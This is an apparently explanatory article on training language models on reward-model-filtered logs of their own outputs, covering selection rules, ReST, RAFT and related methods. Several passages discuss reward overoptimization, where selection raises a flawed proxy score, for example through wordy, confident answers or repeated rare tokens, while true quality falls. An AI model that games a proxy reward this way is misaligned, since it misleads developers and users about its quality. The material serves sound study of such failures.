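# Filtering logged model outputs by reward-model score for self-training

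## What the filtering loop is and the terms it needs

Filtering logged outputs by reward-model score is a way to train a language model on a selection of its own past answers. Suppose an assistant answers a million user prompts in a month and its developer stores the conversations in a log. A second model, the reward model, gives each answer a score that estimates how much people would like it. The developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth and trains the next version of the assistant to imitate those 100,000 answers. Once the new version is in use, the developer can repeat the procedure on its logged answers.

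### The parts of one round

The *policy* is the language model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and means a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, an action is an answer. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). A *logged output* is an answer that the policy gave a user in deployment, stored with its conversation. A *round* is one cycle of collecting outputs, scoring them, keeping some and training on those. The *starting model* is the policy before the first round. *Top-fraction filtering* keeps the highest-scoring share q of the outputs, with q = 0.1 in the example.

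The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer treats the kept answers as if a teacher had written them and adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the average of −log π(y | x) over them, which makes the kept answers more probable. Training does not use the 900,000 discarded answers, even as examples of what to avoid. The policy becomes less likely to produce them only because its probabilities must sum to one.

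Lambert describes the same sequence of generating, scoring, selecting and fine-tuning in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, and notes that the method is common but poorly documented. In Lambert's version, the developer chooses the prompts and generates several new answers to each, whereas a deployment log usually contains only one answer per prompt, and the developer did not choose the prompts.

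### How a reward model learns from comparisons

An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices. The reward model is usually a language model to which the developer has attached a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single number, the score r, for a prompt and answer together. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s, ties scores to choices. As Lambert gives it in *Reward Modeling*, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

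P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), about 0.73. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. If the annotator picked B, the training step raises B's score and lowers A's. Over the whole set of comparisons, training moves the scores toward the values whose predicted probabilities best fit the recorded choices.

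Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%. Both answers in a training pair reply to the same prompt, so adding 3 to the score of every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the answers to another, would not change how well the model fits its data. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an answer scoring 2.0 on a question about tax is better than one scoring 1.5 on a request for a poem, but taking the top tenth of a whole log relies on that kind of ranking. Partly for this reason, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning under that name, ranks answers only against others to the same prompt.

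The fit is also well short of perfect. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on human choices between assistant replies, and it agreed with the annotators on 75.48% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human judgements. Annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, according to earlier studies cited in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

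### Proxy score, true reward and gold reward model

The *proxy score* is the number a reward model gives an answer. Developers use it in place of the *true reward*, the quality that people want, which logs don't record. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives two examples of how the two can differ: wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score when repeated.

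Measuring the gap between a proxy reward and the true reward is expensive because it requires many human judgements at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This *gold reward model* labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy model's score and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. Measuring the gap this way takes only computing time.

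Later experiments have kept the design but added noise to the labels. Human labels contradict one another, so Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels before training their proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Its noisy variant drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and about a third of them differed from the noiseless ones.

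A gold reward model is still a neural network, and these experiments measure a small model's failure to imitate a large one. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both, so any mistake that such models tend to share would not have shown up as a gap between them. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and their proxies from different model families, which reduces this problem somewhat, but they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

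### Distance from the starting model

Each round changes the policy, and *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures by how much. For one prompt, with π the trained policy and π₀ the starting model,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If a prompt has only two possible answers, the starting model might give each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy might give the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, which is 0.37 nats. It would be 0 for an unchanged policy and log 2, or 0.69 nats, for one that always gave the first answer. The divergence can be larger when the policy favours answers that were rare at the start. If it always gives an answer that once had a probability of 0.01, the divergence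 is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If it gives any probability to an answer that the starting model could never produce, the divergence is infinite. Dong and colleagues, whose method includes an optional KL penalty, put the trained policy first in the formula because a penalty of this form discourages answers that the starting model would hardly ever give.

Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so experimenters sample answers from the trained policy. They average the logarithm of the ratio over each prompt's answers, then average the results over prompts.

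KL divergence measures how far a model's output distribution has moved from the original model's, whether or not the change is useful. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than picking the best of several answers to produce similar gains or similar damage, and they advise against using it to compare training methods. Within a single method, it is a workable measure of how selective the developer has been.

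*Overoptimization* is the stage at which further selection raises the proxy score while true reward falls. In experiments with gold reward models, it typically follows a stage in which both rise.

Overfitting differs from overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy really has improved at the proxy objective, but the objective itself was flawed. A developer who checks the proxy score on fresh prompts may therefore miss the problem.

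### From self-training to reward-ranked fine-tuning

The idea of teaching a machine with its own output is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a device that learns to detect an unknown pattern. With a teacher, the device converges to the optimal detector. Scudder showed that when the device learns from its own output instead, it falls short of the optimum but does almost as well in any practical case. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) describes this method, known as *self-training*, as probably the earliest idea for using unlabelled data in classification, and traces it through further papers from 1967 and 1970.

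Self-training usually begins with a classifier trained on a few labelled examples. The classifier labels more examples, and the developer retrains it on the old and new labels together. The developer includes only the most confident new labels, either those above a threshold or a fixed top proportion. This is close to top-fraction filtering, with confidence in place of a reward score. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Training* that some selection is necessary because a classifier retrained on all its own labels at once would perform just as it did before. Similarly, a language model trained to imitate its own unfiltered log relearns the distribution it already has, so any improvement has to come from the filter. The filter can also let errors through, and Amini and colleagues report a known snowball effect in which wrong labels from one iteration lead to more in the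 next.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, added a stronger source of training data to the loop and called the result *expert iteration*. They applied it to Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The expert was a slow tree search that ran 10,000 simulations for each move, and the apprentice was a neural network that learned to imitate the expert's choices. The trained network then guided the next search toward promising moves, which made the expert stronger and gave the next apprentice better play to copy. Search guided by such a network won 97% of its games against unguided search. The final program started with no knowledge of good play and defeated MoHex 1.0, the most recent champion program then publicly available.

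Gains could build on one another in this way because the rules of Hex determine the winner. Some language-model tasks come close to having such a clear test. The STaR method (2022), for example, keeps a model's worked solutions when the final answer is correct. Most requests to an assistant have no answer key to check against. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that cites STaR, names the quality of the filter as the bottleneck for repeated self-improvement.

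In April 2023, Dong and colleagues used a reward model as the filter. Their procedure draws several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest proxy score (a rule called *best-of-n*), fine-tunes the model on those answers, and repeats the process with the fine-tuned model. In August 2023, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues published *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, which describes a variant for machine translation that filters by rising score thresholds. They note its similarity to Scudder's self-training. Lambert lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the well-known systems that have used reward-model selection.

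### Why developers use it, and what repetition adds

Dong and colleagues treat proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps generating and scoring new answers as it trains, as the main alternative to filtering. They describe it as less stable than supervised training, and it typically needs four models in memory at once. Filtering can load one model at a time, because generating, scoring and training are separate jobs, and it has few settings to tune. Gulcehre and colleagues add that one stored dataset can be reused for several training steps, which reduces the computation spent on generating data. A developer can also read the selected answers before training on them and may notice that the filter is selecting for the wrong thing. Filtering saves even more computation for a deployed assistant, because the logged answers already exist.

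*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training on logs that uses the user's next message instead of a reward score. If that message complains about the tone of a response, for example, the model will answer differently with the complaint in its context, and the method trains it toward that changed behaviour.

Training on filtered outputs can also be a form of reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that training models on curated records of their own deployment, with suitable weights on the records, is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a binary reward. When a validation step chose the records, a 4-billion-parameter model more than doubled its performance on planning problems within five generations. The paper also warns that when users curate the records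 indirectly, the next model trains on an implicit reward that can be hard to control.

A reward-model filter makes the reward explicit, but that reward is partly wrong. The top tenth of a log contains both good answers and answers that the reward model scores too highly, and the next version learns to produce more of both. In the second round, the same reward model scores a log that may already contain more of these overrated answers, and the developer again keeps the top tenth. The central question is whether true reward keeps rising over repeated rounds or eventually falls, and how a developer who sees only the proxy score could tell.

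## Selection rules: thresholds, best-of-n and ReST

A selection rule turns proxy scores into a training set by comparing each answer's score with a fixed threshold, with the scores of all other answers in the log, or with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Keeping the top tenth of a log is an example of the second kind. The choice of comparison determines which prompts the next policy learns from and whether the filter stays equally strict as the policy improves.

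### Five rules on one table of scores

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert demonstrates two selection rules on a small invented table of scores for four answers (a to d) to each of five prompts. Other rules can use the same scores.

| Prompt | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
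| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An absolute threshold keeps every answer whose score exceeds a fixed number τ. Top-fraction filtering over all prompts ranks the 20 answers together and keeps the top fraction q. Top-fraction filtering within each prompt ranks each prompt's answers separately and keeps the top fraction q of each group. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, which is the top quarter when each prompt has four answers. Sampling in proportion to the exponentiated score keeps each answer with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r is the answer's score, r_max is the highest score for the same prompt, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

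| Rule | Answers kept | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, τ = 0.55 | 1a, 2b, 2c, 3a, 3d, 4c, 4d, 5d | 8 |
| Top quarter over all prompts | 1a, 2b, 3a, 3d, 4c | 5 |
| Top half within each prompt | 1a, 1c, 2b, 2c, 3a, 3d, 4c, 4d, 5a, 5d | 10 |
| Best-of-4 | 1a, 2b, 3a, 4c, 5d | 5 |
| Exponentiated score, β = 0.2 | 1a, 2b, 3a, 4c, 5d and a random few of the rest | 8.6 on average |

Selecting the top quarter over all prompts and selecting the best of 4 for each prompt both keep five answers, but the top quarter includes two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. The reward model's training comparisons would be fitted equally well if every answer to prompt 5 scored 0.3 higher. Best-of-4 would then keep the same five answers, but the top quarter would gain 5a and 5d and lose 1a and 3d. Prompt 1 would drop out of the training set even though its answers and their scores had not changed. Dong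 and colleagues call selection within each prompt local ranking and selection across all prompts global ranking, and note that global ranking needs only one answer per prompt.

Ranking within each prompt keeps an answer to every prompt, including those the policy always handles badly, where it trains the policy on the least bad attempt. Gulcehre and colleagues worried that a single threshold might instead leave no examples for hard prompts. They tried setting a threshold for each prompt, either at a point between the average and highest scores of its answers or at a percentile of those scores. In their translation experiments, the percentile version did about as well as the single threshold.

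Raising n makes best-of-n stricter, with diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues bound the gap between the average score of the best of n answers and the policy's average by a constant times the square root of log n. Their 7-billion-parameter model started with an average score of 0.77, and repeated rounds of best-of-n training raised it to 2.18 with n = 8, 2.25 with n = 16 and 2.33 with n = 32. In similar runs, convergence took 5 hours with n = 8 and about 7 with n = 32.

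Lambert suggests comparing any selection rule with a control that trains on the same number of answers, chosen at random. If the model trained on the selected answers does no better than the control, the reward model is not giving a useful signal on those prompts.

### Where the name "rejection sampling" comes from

Developers often call best-of-n followed by fine-tuning *rejection sampling*. The term comes from computational statistics, where it means sampling from a distribution p that is hard to sample directly by drawing from an easier distribution s and discarding some of the draws. The method uses a constant M chosen so that M · s(y) is never below p(y). It keeps each draw y with probability p(y) / (M · s(y)), and the kept draws follow p exactly.

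For example, suppose s gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the target probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With M = 1.6, A always survives and B survives a quarter of the time. Out of 100 draws, on average 50 As and 12.5 Bs remain, which matches the target ratio of 80 to 20.

In Lambert's account of the analogy with rejection sampling, the target is the distribution of high-quality answers, the current policy is the easier distribution to sample from, and the reward model's scores determine which answers are discarded. Best-of-n fits this only loosely, because whether an answer is selected depends on the other answers' scores, while in true rejection sampling the chance of accepting a draw depends on that draw alone. For example, an answer scoring 0.7 is selected in row 1 of the table but would not be in row 2. The developer also never specifies a target distribution, and the distribution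 of selected answers changes with n. An absolute threshold does meet the statistical definition. Its target is the policy's distribution restricted to answers scoring above τ, and each draw is accepted with probability 1 if it scores above τ and 0 otherwise.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, apply the statistical method with an explicit target:

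p(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This target is the policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. The target gives the survival probability e^((r − r_max)/β) used above. In row 1 of the table, β = 0.2 gives the four answers survival probabilities of 1, 0.14, 0.37 and 0.08. With β = 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues normally used, these become 1, 0.45, 0.67 and 0.37. As β approaches zero, only the top answer survives, and as β grows without limit, every answer does.

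The method is exact only as the number of candidates grows without limit, since a small batch may not contain the model's best possible answer. Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt, kept 8, and built preference pairs from those for a different kind of training. They think best-of-n relies too heavily on the reward model. They treat β as a measure of how far to trust that model and advise a larger value when it is unreliable.

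### ReST: one set of answers, rising thresholds

ReST, the method of Gulcehre and colleagues, filters one large set of answers several times with an ever higher threshold. It begins with a policy trained on human-written examples, which in their experiments were translations, and goes through these steps:

1. *Grow.* The current policy writes many answers to each training prompt (100 per sentence for the German–English data). The developer adds the original human-written answers and scores the whole collection with the reward model.
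2. *Improve.* The developer sets a threshold τ above the collection's average score and fine-tunes the policy on the answers that exceed it.
3. The developer raises τ and fine-tunes again on the same collection, starting from the policy that the previous Improve step produced.
4. When the thresholds run out or the average score on held-out prompts stops rising, the latest policy writes a new collection, and the cycle starts again.

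The filter F(x, y; τ) equals 1 if the score of y exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Each Improve step minimizes the average of F(x, y; τ) · (−log π(y | x)) over the collection. Gulcehre and colleagues scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and used the thresholds 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. They left out some of the lower thresholds when they ran fewer steps.

In the table of 20 scores, a threshold of 0.7 would keep 2b, 3a and 4c, 0.8 would keep only 3a, and 0.9 would keep nothing. ReST therefore needs a large collection of outputs. Even then, each step trains on fewer examples than the last. Language models quickly overfit small datasets, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate as they raised the threshold.

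The threshold starts above the current policy's average score so that a new policy that faithfully reproduced the kept answers would have a higher average score. This holds for any scoring function, good or bad, so it guarantees a higher proxy score but not a higher true reward.

The human-written answers in the mixture are *anchor data*, text from outside the loop that keeps the policy near its starting point. Gulcehre and colleagues included them to keep the policy from degenerating, as models trained repeatedly on their own output can. But these answers also have to pass the filter. At a threshold of 0.99, only the human translations that the reward model rates almost perfect remain, so the anchor shares any bias the reward model has.

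### RAFT keeps a fixed share

Gulcehre and colleagues point out that RAFT, Dong and colleagues' method, is a special case of ReST. It has one Improve step per Grow step, and its threshold is a fixed quantile of the current scores. In RAFT's language-model experiments, each round used 2,048 prompts and made two training passes over the highest-scoring answers. The score levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds with n = 16 or 32, and after 15 to 18 with n = 8.

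A fixed threshold and a fixed share can select the same answers in the first round and then diverge. Suppose a tenth of the starting model's answers score above 0.7, and after some training half might. A threshold of 0.7 now keeps half the answers and changes the policy much less than before. If nearly all answers eventually pass, further rounds barely change it. Top-fraction filtering still keeps only a tenth, because its cut-off rises as scores rise. It is as selective in later rounds as in the first, even if the remaining differences in score are mostly errors of the reward model. ReST's rising thresholds also keep the filter selective, but only until the schedule ends.

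RAFT can apply a KL penalty when ranking answers, subtracting a multiple of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) from each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring one. Stronger penalties reduced the KL divergence but also lowered the final score, from 2.14 without a penalty to 2.03 with the largest penalty tested.

### ReST-EM uses a check for the right answer

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) adapts ReST to mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the final answer or run the code against tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same answers, so raising it has no effect and each round needs only one Improve step.

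ReST-EM is named after expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step reweights the current policy's distribution by the reward, q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · π(y | x). With rewards of 0 and 1, q is the policy's distribution restricted to correct answers. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, each correct solution is five times as likely under q, and wrong ones have zero probability. The maximization step fits the next policy to q by minimizing KL(q ‖ π), which is the same as fine-tuning on the correct samples. If both steps are exact, alternating between them never reduces a lower bound on the log-probability of a correct answer.

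Singh and colleagues made three practical changes to ReST. They left out human-written solutions. They restarted fine-tuning from the original base model in every round, which gave similar results on the training task and better results on a coding test outside it. They also kept at most 10 of the 32 or 64 solutions sampled per problem, because easy problems would otherwise have supplied most of the training set. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* keeps only the solution with the shortest plan for each task. Keeping several solutions per task, or breaking ties at random, made the results worse.

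Repeating the loop helped in mathematics. A large PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% on the MATH benchmark after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. On the APPS programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the test score fell in the second while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS had only 2,342 training problems while MATH had 7,500. More rounds can therefore lower test scores even when the filter makes few mistakes.

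The filter accepts some solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. These became much more common when Singh and colleagues showed the model the correct answer and asked for a solution, as STaR does for hard problems.

Replacing a correctness check with a learned score changes the loop in two ways. First, the mathematics of expectation–maximization still applies, but the bound that never falls is now on the probability of a high proxy score. Second, selection no longer stops by itself. With a correctness check, it stops once the policy solves a problem every time, because every sample passes and q equals the policy. A reward model nearly always scores one of two answers higher, even when people would find them equally good, so a rule that keeps the top share can continue selecting indefinitely.

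### Filtering as reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1

REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, tries to raise the average reward J of the policy's answers. It samples answers from the policy and moves the parameters along the average of R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x), where R is the reward and ∇log π is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. Now let R be 1 for an answer that the filter keeps and 0 for one it drops. If the filter keeps N₊ of N answers, the dropped ones contribute nothing, and the estimate is

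∇J ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇log π(y | x), summed over the kept answers

Fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log π over the same kept answers, so its gradient is

∇L = −(1/N₊) · Σ ∇log π(y | x), summed over the kept answers

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* proves that ∇J ≈ −(N₊/N) · ∇L, where J is the average reward, L is the fine-tuning loss, and N₊/N is the fraction of outputs kept. A step that lowers the loss therefore points in the same direction as a step that raises the average reward. If the filter keeps the top tenth of outputs, the reinforcement-learning step is a tenth as long as the fine-tuning step, which a larger learning rate would make up for.

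Fine-tuning on the kept answers changes the model in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for kept answers and 0 for rejected ones. For example, a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the filter keeps A and B. Fine-tuning changes the logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities, in the proportions +0.15, +0.45 and −0.60. REINFORCE changes them by +0.06, +0.18 and −0.24. These changes are 0.4 times as large, and 0.4 is the share of sampled answers that the filter keeps.

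The match between fine-tuning and REINFORCE is exact only while the policy is still the one that produced the answers. REINFORCE requires samples from the current policy, whereas fine-tuning keeps using the old ones. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore limit the comparison to the start of training. In the example, fine-tuning settles at 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, the proportions in the kept data. REINFORCE with fresh samples has no particular split to settle at, because every split between A and B earns a reward of 1. B's share tends to grow because the policy samples B more often.

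Let u be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of a kept answer. That answer contributes to the average reward in proportion to u, while its contribution to the fine-tuning objective is in effect proportional to 1 + log u, which is never larger than u. The two values are equal at u = 1, but they are 2 and 1.69 at u = 2, and 10 and 3.3 at u = 10. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward, and the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from its starting point. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) credits this view to Qin and Springenberg, who tighten the bound by weighting each answer by u, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8.

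In best-of-n, whether an answer gets a reward of 1 depends on the other n − 1 answers sampled with it. Its average reward is the probability that it scores higher than all of them, which is F^(n−1), where F is the share of the policy's answers that score lower. With n = 4, the average reward is 0.73 for an answer at the 90th percentile and 0.125 for a median answer.

The equivalence needs a correction when the training set includes text that the current policy did not write. *GFT* (2026) treats fine-tuning on an outside demonstration as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing it exactly and a weight of 1/π(y | x). A human-written answer that the policy would give with probability 0.01 thus has a weight of 100. Answers from earlier versions of the policy fall in between. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* shows that if they make up a share λ of the kept data,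 the effective reward of a kept answer is proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ · π_old(y | x) / π(y | x)

With λ = 0.5, an answer that the old version gave with probability 0.2 and the current one gives with probability 0.05 has an effective reward of 2.5. If the probabilities are swapped, the effective reward is 0.625. Training on old logs therefore moves the policy back toward the old version, even when every answer in them passes the filter.

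### What the rejected answers could add

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that when answers are rewarded as right or wrong, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reduces to something close to repeated filtering and fine-tuning, except that rejected answers have a weight too. GRPO draws several answers to a prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58, whereas RAFT would give them 1 and 0.

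Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much the negative weights matter. They trained two models on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers, drawing four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. They tuned each algorithm separately. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

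| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model and within one point on the Llama model, but it trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. RAFT++ also ignores rejected answers, but it corrects for changes in the policy between sampling and training. It weights answers by the ratio u and stops reinforcing them when u leaves a set range. This reduced the gap to GRPO to 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, so most of plain RAFT's disadvantage came from treating old samples as fresh ones. Weighting without the limit on u did worse than plain RAFT.

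REINFORCE, which also trains on the rejected answers, using rewards of +1 and −1, scored below RAFT++ on both models and below plain RAFT on the Llama model. When Xiong and colleagues tested GRPO's components separately, the largest gain came from removing prompts on which all four answers were wrong, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. GRPO gives such prompts no weight because every answer's reward equals the average. Their variant, Reinforce-Rej, drops prompts whose answers are all wrong or all right, and it matched GRPO.

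By ignoring rejected answers, RAFT++ mainly lost variety. It learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but the entropy of its answers, a measure of how varied they are, fell much more quickly. Its progress then slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to reduced exploration, since a policy that keeps repeating similar solutions seldom finds new ones. Part of the reason may be how the methods treat prompts for which all four sampled answers are correct. GRPO learns nothing from these prompts, while RAFT++ makes the four answers more likely at the expense of equally good ones it didn't sample. When the researchers raised the upper limit on u from 1.2 to 1.28 for the Llama model, both entropy and later gains held up better.

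*ReST-RL* (2025) uses filtering to choose starting points for GRPO. It keeps the opening of a high-scoring answer, has the current policy write new continuations, and trains on those with GRPO. The developer has to generate and score these continuations, because a log of finished conversations doesn't contain them.

All of these comparisons relied on known right answers. With a learned score, rejection is much weaker evidence that an answer is bad, because a top-tenth filter rejects 90% of a log, including many answers that are nearly as good as those it keeps or that the reward model underrates. Training against them would suppress good behaviour. Training against rejected answers can also destabilize the model, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and an algorithm can keep lowering it indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping negative examples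 as a simple way to avoid this, since the remaining objective has an upper bound. Logged answers often come from an older policy, so that stability is a strong reason to accept the loss of variety in a single round.

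## Applying a reward-model filter to deployment logs

A deployment log usually holds one answer per prompt, so the developer can't rank answers to the same prompt. The developer can only compare an answer's reward-model score with a fixed threshold or with the scores of answers to other prompts, and different versions of the model may have generated those answers.

### What a log contains

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages opened a conversation, and 40% made a new request within one. Another 27% repeated a request with a correction or clarification, 5% repeated one without either, and 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were corrections or clarifications.

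Some traffic is of little use for training. Jin and colleagues removed a template for writing image-generator prompts, and they dropped users with more than 100 conversations because programs had often written their messages. Variety among users also helped, as a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on the same amount of data from ten.

Logs contain outputs from several model versions because developers replace models and test new ones alongside old ones. Meta typically gives each arm of such a test 10% of traffic, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on its social chatbots. If an older version wrote longer answers and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a filter over the whole log will keep many of the old answers, and self-training will teach the current policy to imitate them.

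Fine-tuning on logged answers from older models can make a newer model worse. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Its score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. No reward model had filtered the answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so a good filter would probably have reduced the damage. But a filter can't select answers better than the best ones in the log. A developer who stores the model version with each answer can at least drop the oldest answers or rank each version's answers separately.

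A reward model may also have already picked the answers in the log. Suppose the deployed assistant drafts four answers and shows the user the one with the highest proxy score. The shown answer falls below the policy's F-th quantile only if all four drafts do, which has probability F⁴. To be in the top tenth of shown answers, an answer needs F⁴ > 0.9, or F > 0.974. If prompts have similar score distributions, keeping the top tenth of this log therefore sets the same score cutoff as keeping the top 2.6%, or one in 38, of everything the policy writes. When both stages use the same reward model, an answer that it overrates benefits from the same mistake twice. The log should therefore record how many drafts there were and which model scored them.

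### One cut-off selects prompts as well as answers

Suppose half the prompts in a log are about coding and half ask for emotional support. Scores for coding answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for support answers have a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, a single cut-off has these effects:

| Cut-off | Coding answers kept | Support answers kept | Coding share of the training set |
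|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 96% |
| 2.85 (the top tenth of the log) | 19.8% | 0.2% | 99% |

With a cut-off of 2, the filter keeps 25,000 coding answers and about 1,140 emotional support answers from a log of 100,000 split evenly between the two. An average coding answer passes, but a support answer has to score two standard deviations above the average for support answers. As a result, the next version learns almost nothing about emotional support.

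The difference between the two means may not reflect any difference in quality, because the reward model's training does not determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. If the model scored every support answer 2 points higher, the training set would be half coding and half support.

Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored systematically lower regardless of difficulty, and role-play and romance prompts were over-represented by a factor of four. A filter that keeps high-scoring outputs would instead remove many of these conversations.

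Scores from a model trained on user reactions have a similar problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji on an answer. Its output is a probability with the same meaning for every prompt, but users gave hearts mostly in a few areas, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A single cut-off would favour those topics even if the answers to other prompts were just as good.

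Differences in reward-model score between prompts can still carry information about answer quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored the answers with six reward models and kept the top 30% for each model. The kept answers had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from twelve separately generated answers, left the order of answers within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept set for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

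Selecting by raw score yielded better-rated answers, partly because it favored prompts to which most answers were good. Subtracting the average scores moved selections away from those prompts. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski detected no difference between models fine-tuned on the two kinds of selection, so it remains unclear whether training on many easily answered prompts makes a better model.

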